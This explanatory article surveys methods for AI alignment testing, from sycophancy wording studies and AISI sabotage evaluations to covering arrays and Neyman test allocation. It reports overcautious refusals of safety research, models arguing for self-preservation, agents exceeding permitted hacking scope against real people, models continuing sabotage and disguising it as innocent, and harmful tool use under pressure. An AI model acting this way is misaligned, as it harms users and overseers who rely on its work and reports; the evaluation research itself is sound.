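The wording of a message is easy to record. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how wording affects *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and a language model rewrote each question as ten claims. The claims varied in certainty, in whether they used "I" or "the user", and in whether they affirmed or denied the point.

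GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts, and two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 15 for sycophancy. Answers to questions scored close to zero, while answers to claims scored 24 percentage points higher.

The published coefficients also let us compare features. The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Read in the standard way, the coefficients give these multipliers for the odds of a higher sycophancy score.

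| Change | Odds multiply by about |
|---|---|
| Question to claim | 34 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-4o as the model answering | 5 |
| GPT-5 to Sonnet 4.5 as the judge | 4 |
| Plain statement to firm conviction | 2.6 |
| Medical topic to hobby | 1.5 |
| "The user believes" to "I believe" | 1.25 |

The rows for models, judges and topics also include results from experiments with remedies, so the comparison is rough. Even so, topic was one of the weaker features for sorting the prompts, though it seems the natural choice. Changing the judge had a larger effect than changing the topic, so evaluators need to use the same judge for every group they compare.

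The 34 figure probably exaggerates how much wording matters. Three of the five things the judges scored were excessive agreement, avoiding disagreement and matching the user's preferences, and a neutral question gives a model no opinion to agree with. The effect of certainty is better evidence that wording matters, because the user makes a claim in every version. All of these results come from single messages. Dubois and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave in more readily when users argued back over several turns.

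### A simulated research assistant

AISI's case study of an AI research assistant varied features of a whole agent task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, wanted to know whether a model working inside an AI company would sabotage research meant to make AI safer. They modified Petri to imitate Anthropic's coding agent and built each scenario from four features:

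- **Research motivation:** a safety aim, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or a general one, such as better mathematics
- **Activity:** for example, generating training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor
- **Replacement threat:** whether the research would change the target model itself or a different model
- **Autonomy:** whether the target model worked alone or with a user

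The target models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers compared five sets of scenarios, removing the safety aim, the threat or the auditor's instruction to look for misbehaviour. They don't report the total number of scenarios or runs, and they show refusal rates only in charts.

The judge flagged a small share of transcripts as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the model gave a reasonable justification for imperfect work. Because the researchers confirmed no sabotage in any group, the study can't show which features affect it.

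The study is more informative about refusals. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research, and refused much more often when it had a safety aim. In some refusals, the model argued that a model's self-preservation was worth protecting. Removing the replacement threat did not change the overall refusal rate. Outside the tests, a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to format text describing the study's scenarios, and it declined to help with research involving deception.

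GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less, but the comparison is not quite fair because the researchers chose the safety aims partly based on how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5 had reacted to them. The list was therefore partly tailored to the two models that refused most.

The study also shows that a scenario may stop matching the label an evaluator gave it. The auditor, which was told to find misbehaviour, sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them more worrying. For example, it turned a project to improve mathematics into one that taught models to solve pupils' homework instead of giving teaching advice. An evaluator who trusted the label "general research" would have put the resulting refusals in the wrong group. A judge should therefore check the finished context, up to the tested reply, against its label.

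Research motivation also affected test awareness. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. Both mentioned it less often in the general research scenarios. Results could therefore differ between two groups because one looks more like a test.

Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, or after some trigger they didn't try. They tested a limited set of activities and aims, and only one route to harm. AISI called for better ways to search for failures while keeping scenarios realistic in its November 2025 summary, *Investigating models for misalignment*.

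### A later round with 297 scenarios

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) describes the next round, which tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The 297 scenarios varied in motivation, method and threat, and the model always worked alone. AISI again found no spontaneous sabotage. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so research motivation, which had been very informative for Sonnet 4.5, no longer separated the groups. Evaluators therefore need to recheck which features are useful with each new model.

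What had already happened in the trajectory did make a difference. In a new test, AISI gave each model a prefix in which the agent had already reasoned about sabotage and begun it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview carried on from a prefix that included such reasoning, it presented the work as innocent in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI points out that models may never encounter such a history in real use, although one model could inherit another's unfinished work. All four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

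A list of features drawn up around one threat can miss others. AISI reported that in routine tests of hacking skill in July 2026, agents went beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI says some of this activity was directed at real people and organisations. None of the scenarios about research sabotage, whatever their motivation, method or threat, would have represented these runs.

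### Pressure and the names of tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 979 scenarios involving hacking, biology, chemistry or AI systems that copy themselves. Each agent has a task and two tools that could complete it. One tool is harmful, and the agent receives an explicit warning about its consequences. The safe tool always returns an error that attributes the failure to the underlying computer system. Messages then put the agent under one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, self-preservation, the chance of more power, and awareness of evaluation. Pairing every scenario with every kind of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

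The models chose the harmful tool significantly more often under high pressure than under none. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which reflects how often it did so, reached 79.0% under pressure. The tools' names also mattered a great deal. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when a tool's name openly referred to forcing an escalation of privileges, and 59.3% when the name referred only to enabling direct access to the logs, although the tool's function and warnings were identical. An evaluator who grouped contexts by permissions alone would have put both versions in the same group.

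These scores can't be used to estimate behaviour in ordinary use, because the safe tool never works in these tests, so the agent must either fail the task or do harm. Comparisons between levels of pressure are more trustworthy, since the safe tool was broken at every level. But pressure may matter much less when the safe tool works. Finding out would have required varying both the pressure and whether the safe tool worked.

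### Twelve features at once

AISI's largest experiment of this kind varied many features together. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran 23 models through 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples. In one environment, the model decides which workplace messages a chief executive sees and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it runs a spam filter and can discard a security alert about an AI. The researchers call such acts *unsanctioned behaviour*.

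The researchers varied 12 features, choosing each one's value at random for every run. Six of them, such as a threat to the AI or human review of its actions, should matter if a model misbehaves in pursuit of some aim. The other six included instructions, irrelevant filler text and the date. An environment that used every value of every feature would have about 7.4 million combinations. The researchers averaged only about 2,500 runs for each pairing of a model with an environment, but they didn't need every combination because each run provides evidence about all 12 features. For a feature with two values, for example, roughly half the runs have each value.

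They then fitted the equation

log(odds of unsanctioned behaviour) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

where b is a starting level for that model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature's current value. Adding c on this scale multiplies the odds by eᶜ.

In AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the two strongest of the first six features were a stated goal in the system prompt and a conflict between the AI's goals and those of the people around it. Each changed the odds of an unsanctioned act by a factor of roughly 1.5. An increase of that size would raise a rate of 1% to about 1.5%, and a rate of 50% to 60%. Instructions to avoid misbehaviour, and instructions to act independently or to consult people, also had large effects. Neither the date nor whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything had much effect.

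These results support grouping contexts by the content of the system prompt and by whether goals conflict, and are evidence against grouping them by date. When a stated goal or a conflict had a clear effect in a single model and environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects. Filler text, the closest the experiment came to testing a longer context, increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, had almost no effect on Google's and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. A feature can therefore be worth including for only some companies' models.

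The researchers also had to avoid a bias that affects many experiments on rare misbehaviour. Their first environments produced almost none, so they had to rework them. Suppose researchers keep adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the adjustments were chosen to suit the version with the threat, and some of their success was luck. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this bias by trying each adjustment on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They say it remains unclear how well the results carry over to more natural situations, since the final environments were still designed to provoke misbehaviour.

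### Why one feature at a time is not enough

In the main equation, each feature multiplies the odds of misbehavior by the same amount, whatever the values of the other features. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs with neither of two features, and each feature multiplies the odds by 1.5, it should misbehave in about 2.2% of runs with both. When the true rate for the combination is very different, the features *interact*.

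The AISI data contain an example of features interacting. In one environment, the user asks an AI assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 practically always complied unless the scenario included a conflict of goals. With a conflict, they often held back, and the effect was too large to fit on the researchers' chart, even though the average effect was 1.5. The models may have held back for a harmless reason, since they often asked the user for clarification before proceeding. Rahn and colleagues also found an interaction between Chinese, questions about future technology and ordered lists.

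Evaluators who change one feature at a time can miss such combinations. For the six features of a coding session, with five values each, this method takes 1 + 6 × 4 = 25 tests, starting from a calm, short, routine session. There are 15 ways to choose two features and 25 pairs of values for each choice, or 375 pairs in total. The 25 tests include only 135 of them. The other 240 occur only when two features differ from the starting session at once, as when an impatient user meets failing checks.

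The best recent measurement of this gap comes from models that answer questions about pictures. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) damaged the picture in five ways and the wording of the question in five ways, each at four strengths, giving 40 single changes and 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. Among the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly both undamaged and under all 40 single changes, it failed 29% under at least one combination. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 26%. In one case, the model answered correctly when the picture was slightly blurred or the question contained scanning errors, but gave the wrong colour when both were present.

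Four hundred tests offer more chances to fail than 40, which explains some of the gap. Only about 0.5% of the combined tests failed, but chance variation between runs doesn't explain the gap, since about 90% of the failures happened again when the researchers repeated the tests.

### Covering arrays

With the same 25 tests, an evaluator could include every pair of values. A set of tests that does this is called a *covering array*. Number each feature's values from 0 to 4, and let a and b each run from 0 to 4, which gives 25 tests. The six features then take the values

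a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

where any total of 5 or more is replaced by its remainder after division by 5. Knowing any two of the six values is enough to work out a and b, so every pair of values occurs in exactly one test. Each test contains 15 pairs, and 25 × 15 = 375.

These are the five tests with an impatient user (b = 1), using the features and values from the earlier table of coding sessions.

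| Messages so far | Permissions | Task | System prompt | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit files | add a feature | strict | a tool is broken |
| 5 | run commands | migrate data | self-contradictory | all checks pass |
| 15 | change shared code | release software | none | a few checks fail |
| 40 | change live systems | explain code | brief | most checks fail |
| 100 | read files | fix a bug | long | no checks exist |

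One test pairs the impatient user with a few failing checks at message 15, and a different test pairs the impatient user with a conversation of 40 messages. No test includes the billing session, which combines all three. There are 2,500 triples of values, and 25 tests with 20 triples each can include only 500 of them, or a fifth. An array of 125 tests can include every triple exactly once, but only a fifth of the 9,375 combinations of four values. Only the full set of 15,625 tests includes every combination.

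The test in the table's last row is impossible, because an agent that can only read files can't fix a bug. Evaluators can exclude such combinations, and software for building covering arrays can work around them, but 25 tests may then no longer be enough. The array also treats all values of a feature as equally important. A fifth of its tests have 100 messages, although such sessions are rare, so its raw failure rate doesn't estimate how common failures are in real use.

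### One run is not enough

Covering arrays come from ordinary software testing, where a given input usually either triggers a fault or doesn't. If a language model fails in only 1% of runs of a combination, a single run will miss the failure 99% of the time. The 125-test array includes each pair five times, but if the failure depends on a pair, all five runs will still miss it 95% of the time.

An evaluator needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. Repeating each of the 25 tests 300 times would take 7,500 runs and provide 300 runs of every pair, but four fifths of the triples would never occur. With the same 7,500 runs, the evaluator could instead use 60 different versions of the 125-test array, which would provide 300 runs of every pair and 60 of every triple. If a failure occurred in 1% of runs with one particular triple, this plan would have a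 45% chance of finding it, compared with about 19% for repeating the 25-test array.

Varying the combination of features is usually better for finding failures if new contexts are easy to build, while repeating the same context is better for measuring how often the model fails in it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calculates that detecting a 10-percentage-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, or 2,500 runs for 25 scenarios.

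### Does covering more combinations find more failures?

Covering arrays rest on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few features, as *TestifAI* (2026) notes, and they don't predict how features will interact. The assumption often holds for ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites older analyses of fault reports in which testing all pairs could have found over 70% of the faults, and testing all triples about 90%.

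In their own experiment, they compared 295,624 sets of tests on eight programs, including the Linux kernel, to see whether sets that include more combinations find more faults. On average, the share of triples that a set included explained 59% of the variation in the faults it found. But this figure ranged from under 5% for one group of tests on the file compressor gzip to about 95% for one group on the search tool grep. Coverage of triples is thus a reasonable guide on average but can be almost worthless for a particular program. Evaluators have no comparable figures for alignment failures.

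The picture-question study allows a more direct comparison with other ways of choosing tests. Wan and Wang gave each method 25 combined tests per question and counted how many of the questions with a hidden failure it identified.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering arrays for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
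| Where other models had failed | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays did better than random choice but worse than the simple rule of trying the strongest damage first, because the failures were concentrated in certain combinations and most of an array's tests fall elsewhere. The strongest-first rule also missed some failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations of maximum strength, 14% and 11% failed at some other setting. The models were small and gave short answers, and their failures were mistakes, so these percentages may not apply to a large agent that conceals its work.

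An adaptive search can also do better than a fixed array. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbot inputs by features of style, content and deliberate error, such as slang, type of restaurant or missing words. Its program keeps the combinations that produce the worst answers, mixes and alters their features, and tries again. In tests on harmful requests and two navigation assistants, one of them from BMW, it found on average 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods, which included random choice and tests designed to cover combinations of features. The program removes near-duplicates, but many of the failures may still follow one pattern, as with Huang and colleagues' searchers.

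For alignment tests, a covering array is probably most useful as a minimum, because it ensures that evaluators try every pair of values they thought to list. They can then run further tests on combinations where earlier models failed. In the picture study, that approach needed complete results from three other models, and it works only if new models fail on similar combinations. The refusals that were common in Sonnet 4.5 had almost disappeared by Opus 4.7, so a test plan based on the older model's refusals would have focused on a problem the newer one hardly had.

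## How should a limited number of tests be shared between common and dangerous contexts?

Once evaluators have divided contexts into groups, they must decide how many tests each group gets. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 tests of a new assistant. Everyday chats make up 90% of its use, long emotional conversations 9%, and agent sessions with write access to files 1%. If the tests follow usage, agent sessions get only 100, although they can do the most damage. If the developer moves more tests to agent sessions, it learns less about the chats that nearly everyone has.

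Some evaluators would follow usage, some would weight contexts by severity, and others would search for the worst case.

### The case for following usage

Software engineers debated this question long before language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a classic study of nine IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A team that searched hard and fixed everything it found could therefore spend most of its time on faults that almost no user would ever encounter.

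In Zhao's analogy, searching for faults is like driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres. Testing whether a model is ready for release is like a driving exam, which should resemble normal driving. A driver who fails often in practice isn't necessarily dangerous on the road.

Developers can also check after release whether a forecast based on usage was right, which Williams and colleagues count as an advantage. A score on a set of invented emergencies can't be checked this way. With random samples of real use, evaluators also don't have to predict every kind of failure, though they still need an audit that can detect unfamiliar ones.

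The total number of failures can depend more on how often people make a request than on how often the model mishandles it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) combines benchmark results for Claude 3 Haiku with the frequency of each kind of request in WildChat. The model refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, so it failed about three times as often on the sexual ones. Sexual requests were also 42 times as common in WildChat, which implies about 130 times as many failures on them, assuming that the benchmark's requests are about as hard to refuse as the real ones.

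*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, a paper about self-driving cars, cites research suggesting that tests drawn from ordinary use can find more bugs than tests aimed at suspected weak points. Presumably this happens when testers are wrong about where the weak points are.

The IBM example looks less reassuring at a larger scale, because a fault that causes one failure every 5,000 years on a single machine will cause about 200 failures a year across a million machines. The calculation also treats every failure as equally bad, which is the main objection to allocating tests in proportion to usage.

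### The case for weighting by severity

Safety engineers usually define risk as probability times severity. For a set of groups, the expected harm is the prevalence formula with one more factor, s, for how bad a failure in each group is:

expected harm = w₁p₁s₁ + w₂p₂s₂ + … + wₖpₖsₖ

Supporters of this approach say that evaluators can't avoid judging severity, because counting failures equally gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a deleted database. They think it would be better to choose the weights openly, so that others can object.

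Choosing the numbers is difficult. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. Of those, 14 gave a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

Published scales differ a great deal in how much worse they make the worst failures:

- Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give an agent's violations a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.
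- Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, give 5 points to a failed airline task that involves an irreversible action and 1 point to a failed look-up.
- Yu and colleagues use 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 in their own test of advice to teenagers in distress. They started from clinical levels of urgency and asked experts to turn them into numbers.
- *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. Its researchers chose these values because they gave stable rankings of the models, which is no evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

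Adding weighted failures together can also hide how severe the failures are. On Rabanser and colleagues' scale, an agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as an agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

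### The case for searching for the worst case

People who favor using the tests to search for dangerous failures argue that a single event can do more harm than everything else combined. Suppose a model gives a clumsy answer in one conversation in 1,000 and causes a catastrophe in one in 10 million. If the catastrophe is as bad as 10 million clumsy answers, it accounts for 1,000 times as much of the expected harm. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten clumsy answers but have only a 0.1% chance of containing the catastrophe.

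Attackers don't behave like a random sample either. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that an attacker can send many requests in parallel until one gets a harmful answer. Ordinary users can have a similar effect without meaning harm, because people who find a phrasing that gets round a restriction will share it.

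Misalignment may also appear only in rare contexts and then spread. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes an AI that starts with mostly harmless motives and passes its tests. It then adopts a dangerous goal in a few real sessions, perhaps when it has an unusually ambitious task and far more resources than any test offered. Other copies of the model may pick up that goal from a shared codebase, a memory file or an altered system prompt. The post's example of spreading is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X.

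Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers this the most plausible near-term route to AI that consistently works against its developers. It judged the danger quite unlikely for the models of the time because they were not reliable or stealthy enough and planned poorly over long periods. It expects the danger to grow as models improve.

The prevalence formula doesn't hold if failures can spread, because it assumes that a failure in one session doesn't change the failure rate in others. Suppose one session in a million corrupts a memory file, and 10,000 later sessions read each corrupted file and misbehave. About 1% of all sessions would then go wrong. An evaluator who measured the rate of corruption perfectly would still underestimate the overall failure rate by a factor of 10,000.

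### Replies to the case for searching

The catastrophe calculation depends almost entirely on an invented number, the number of clumsy answers that would be as bad as the catastrophe. If it is 10,000 instead of 10 million, the two problems cause equal expected harm. Nobody can measure the right number, and evaluators who already want to search can easily choose a large one.

A worst case also has no natural frequency, so searching for one can't provide the missing rate. The search has no obvious stopping point either, because the next attempt might find a failure that the first 10,000 missed.

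Sometimes a developer doesn't need to know how often a failure happens. If it would take away an agent's permission to delete customers' backups after seeing a single misuse, a precise rate would add little. The rate matters much more when the remedy makes the product worse for everyone, as a filter does if it also blocks legitimate work. The developer then needs to know how many failures the filter would prevent.

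Redwood Research's argument only partly supports more searching. If a model takes up dangerous goals only when the stakes and resources are real, a simulated worst case may miss them, just as a random sample does. Redwood's post recommends better security controls and continual auditing during deployment.

### Dividing 10,000 tests

If the aim is an accurate overall failure rate, there is a mathematically best way to divide the tests. Evaluators test each group separately and weight its failure rate by the group's share of use, as in importance sampling. They then add the weighted rates to estimate the overall rate, which works if they chose the tests at random within each group.

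Some divisions give a more precise answer than others. The results of pass-or-fail tests with failure rate p have a standard deviation of σ = √(p(1 − p)), and the standard error of the overall estimate (its typical distance from the true rate) is

√(w₁²σ₁²/n₁ + w₂²σ₂²/n₂ + … + wₖ²σₖ²/nₖ)

*Proportional allocation* gives each group tests in proportion to its share of use, and *equal allocation* gives every group the same number. *Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives each group tests in proportion to w × σ, where w is the group's share of use and σ is the standard deviation of results within the group. For a fixed total number of tests, this minimizes the standard error of the overall estimate.

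Suppose the assistant fails in 0.02% of everyday chats, 0.2% of long emotional conversations and 2% of agent sessions. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.02% + 0.09 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.056%

and each group supplies about a third of the failures. The Neyman calculation goes as follows.

| | Everyday chats | Long emotional conversations | Agents with write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use, w | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
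| Failure rate, p | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 0.0141 | 0.0447 | 0.14 |
| w × σ | 0.01273 | 0.00402 | 0.00140 |
| Share of tests | 70.1% | 22.2% | 7.7% |

The next table compares the results. The standard errors are in percentage points.

| Allocation | Everyday | Emotional | Agents | Failures expected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 5.6 | 0.024 |
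| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 74 | 0.023 |
| Neyman | 7,013 | 2,216 | 771 | 21 | 0.018 |

Under equal allocation, the raw failure rate would be about 0.74%, but with the weights all three allocations give 0.056% on average.

Neyman allocation is the most precise here. Proportional allocation would need about 16,900 tests to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 10,000. Even so, Neyman allocation's standard error of 0.018 is about a third of the rate being measured, so the estimate is only rough.

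Agents fail 100 times as often as everyday chats, but Neyman allocation gives them only about eight times as many tests as their share of use would. This is because σ grows with the square root of the failure rate when failures are rare, so a hundredfold difference in failure rate makes only a tenfold difference in σ. Everyday chats still get most of the tests because they make up 90% of use, so even a small error in their estimated failure rate matters. Equal allocation gives everyday chats too few tests, and they account for about nine tenths of the variance in its estimate.

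The allocation that best estimates the overall failure rate may give a poor estimate for a particular group. With 100 agent tests, there is a 13% chance of seeing no failures. With 771, the standard error of the agент failure rate is about 0.5 percentage points, and with 3,333 it is about 0.24. An evaluator who mainly wants to compare groups should therefore lean towards equal allocation.

Equal allocation does slightly better than proportional in this example because the smallest group has the highest failure rate, but it can do much worse. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's answers to an academic exam, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 answers checked, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points for equal allocation, 2.46 for proportional and 2.41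 for Neyman. Most answers had high stated confidence, so equal allocation used many of its checks on groups that hardly affected the overall accuracy.

In experiments with 25 groups of tasks, *FailureScope* (2026) found that proportional allocation worked better with 25 tests or fewer, while equal allocation was slightly better with 100 or more. Splitting 25 tests equally gives each group only one, which provides almost no information about the group's failure rate.

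### If an agent's failure is worse

Now suppose a failure by an agent counts 100 times as much as a failure in a chat. To estimate expected harm as precisely as possible, evaluators should allocate tests in proportion to w × s × σ. The product for agents rises from 0.0014 to 0.14, and their share of tests rises from under 8% to about 89%. Everyday chats get about 810 tests and emotional conversations about 260.

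This allocation makes the estimate of harm much more precise, cutting the standard error of the severity-weighted total from 69% of that total under proportional allocation to 8%. But it raises the standard error of the plain failure rate to 0.051 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. The evaluators would most likely see no failures in the 810 everyday chats and could say very little about what most users will experience.

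The answer also depends heavily on the severity weight. The next table takes the ratio between the highest and lowest non-zero weights in each published scale and applies it to the agents in this example. The researchers did not design their scales for this purpose, so the table shows only how much the choice of weight matters.

| Source of the ratio | Agent failure counts as | Share of tests for agents |
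|---|---|---|
| All failures equal | 1 chat failure | 8% |
| Agent reliability scale | 4 | 25% |
| Airline task scale | 5 | 29% |
| Teenage mental health scale | 10 | 46% |
| Medical advice scale | 24 | 67% |
| The example above | 100 | 89% |

An evaluator could use published severity scales to justify giving dangerous contexts anywhere from a quarter to two thirds of the tests. It therefore makes sense to calculate the allocation for several weights and to report failures by severity, so that readers can apply their own weights.

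### Guessing the failure rates

To use Neyman allocation, evaluators need the standard deviation in each group. This depends on the failure rate that the tests are supposed to measure, so evaluators have to guess the standard deviation beforehand. An earlier model's failure rates may help, but new models can behave very differently. Evaluators therefore usually run a *pilot*, a small first round of tests, to estimate it.

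Pilots work badly when failures are rare. If evaluators run 100 pilot tests in each group of the example, there is a 98% chance that they will see no failures in everyday chats. Putting a failure rate of zero into the formula gives σ = 0, so everyday chats get no more tests, even though they should get 70% of them. The final estimate then leaves out the failures in everyday chats, which are about a third of the total.

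Choi and colleagues avoid this by adding half a failure and half a success to each group's pilot results, so a group with no failures in 100 tests gets an estimated failure rate of about 0.5%. If the pilot finds no failures in either kind of chat and two among the agents, 89% of the remaining 9,700 tests would go to everyday chats, 9% to emotional conversations and 2% to agents. That is close to proportional allocation, and the standard error would be about 0.022. With the adjustment, a pilot this small does little harm but also provides little of the benefit.

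Simply combining the pilot and the main tests tends to underestimate failure rates. A group that has many failures in the pilot by chance gets more main tests, which dilute the overestimate, while a group that has few by chance gets fewer, so the underestimate has more influence. Choi and colleagues correct this by using the pilot results only for the cases the pilot examined and estimating the rest of the group from the main tests alone.

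### Adjusting the allocation during testing

Evaluators can also update their guesses after every test. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, use Thompson sampling, a method that handles uncertainty by choosing at random among plausible guesses. It begins with at least two tests in each group and then repeats three steps:

1. For each group, draw a plausible value of σ at random, given the results so far.
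2. Calculate how much one more test in each group would reduce the variance of the overall estimate if that value were right. This is proportional to w²σ²/[n(n + 1)], where n is the number of tests the group has already had.
3. Run the next test in the group with the largest reduction.

After only a few tests of a group, many values of σ are still plausible, so the method will sometimes draw a high one and test the group again. This makes the method less likely to stop testing a group because of a few early successes.

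Morikawa and colleagues tried the method on two artificial populations and on a text classifier's mistakes on a public collection of online comments. On the comments, its squared error was at most about 8% above that of an ideal Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations. It was 7–14% lower than with equal allocation, about the same improvement as running 8–16% more tests. Simpler rules that relied on a tiny pilot had squared errors up to 34 times the ideal on the comments and up to 79 times on one of the artificial populations.

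*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets its guesses from a weaker, cheaper model instead. The weaker model answers every question ten times. The researchers group the questions by how much its answers vary in meaning, and use the agreement among those answers to estimate the spread in each group. They then check a sample of the stronger model's answers.

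With 70 answers checked, this reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with simple random sampling. The method needed 15–28% fewer checked answers (22.9% on average) to reach the same precision. In one comparison, knowing the true standard deviations would have improved the result only slightly more, so the weaker model was a good enough guide.

These gains come from ordinary benchmarks, mainly academic questions and questions about pictures, where mistakes are common. The lowest group failure rate in Morikawa and colleagues' pass-or-fail experiments was 2%, a hundred times the rate for everyday chats in the example. Large differences between groups make Neyman allocation more valuable. In the example, it cuts the squared error by about 41% compared with proportional allocation. But those differences are harder to learn during the test when failures are rarer. Nobody has yet shown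 which effect is larger for alignment failures.

The weaker-model approach has another problem. A weaker model may be unsure about the same chemistry question as a stronger one, but there is less reason to expect both to hide failing checks in the same sessions. The method also adds 0.75 to every estimate of σ, which keeps a poor guess from distorting the allocation. Since σ for a pass-or-fail test is never above 0.5, the allocation stays fairly close to proportional. In the example, agents would get about 116 tests instead of 771. Evaluators of rare failures would need to add a smaller number and accept more risk from poor guesses.

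Even a perfect adaptive method would optimize only for the goal it was given. Morikawa and colleagues warn that aiming for a precise average can leave few tests for small groups that matter for safety. They advise setting a minimum number of tests for each group in advance and publishing how many each one received.

### Adapting to find costly failures

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury use Thompson sampling for a different goal, finding as many serious failures as possible. Their method draws a plausible failure rate for each scenario, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest result. If a scenario hasn't been run yet, the method predicts its failure rate from features such as whether it involves a payment.

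The test of this method used 824 recorded attempts by a GPT-4o agent at 70 airline customer-service tasks, with 6 to 17 attempts per task. With a limit of 50 attempts, the method reached 86% of the highest possible total of impact points, compared with 25% for spreading attempts evenly. Its advantage disappeared as the number of attempts allowed approached the full 824. A simpler rule, which usually picked the scenario with the highest value of impact multiplied by observed failure rate, reached 82%, so most of the gain came from concentrating on serious scenarios where the agent had already failed.

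The result is less impressive as a measure of discovery because the score counts repeated failures of the same scenario. An evaluator could earn almost all of the points by finding a few irreversible tasks that the agent nearly always fails and running them repeatedly. The searchers trained by Huang and colleagues similarly settled on a single successful pattern. The failures counted in the score were also mostly ordinary mistakes on airline tasks, and the agent failed 46 of the 70 scenarios at least once. Alignment failures are usually much rarer, so the method would have less to learn from.

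### Keeping a random sample and a search apart

Evaluators who want both to estimate the overall failure rate and to search for failures can divide their tests between the two before testing starts. Moving some tests to the search raises the standard error of the estimate only modestly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests. If the developer in the example uses 7,000 tests for the overall rate, with Neyman allocation, and 3,000 for searching, the standard error rises from 0.018 to 0.022 percentage points. This is still lower than the standard error from using all 10,000 tests to estimate the rate with proportional allocation.

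The search's auditors can then rewind conversations, follow hunches and use all 3,000 tests on agents that might delete data, without affecting the estimated rate. If they find a new kind of failure, evaluators can add it to the judge's instructions and check the 7,000 saved transcripts for it without running the target model again. The auditors can also start new searches from failures in the random sample.

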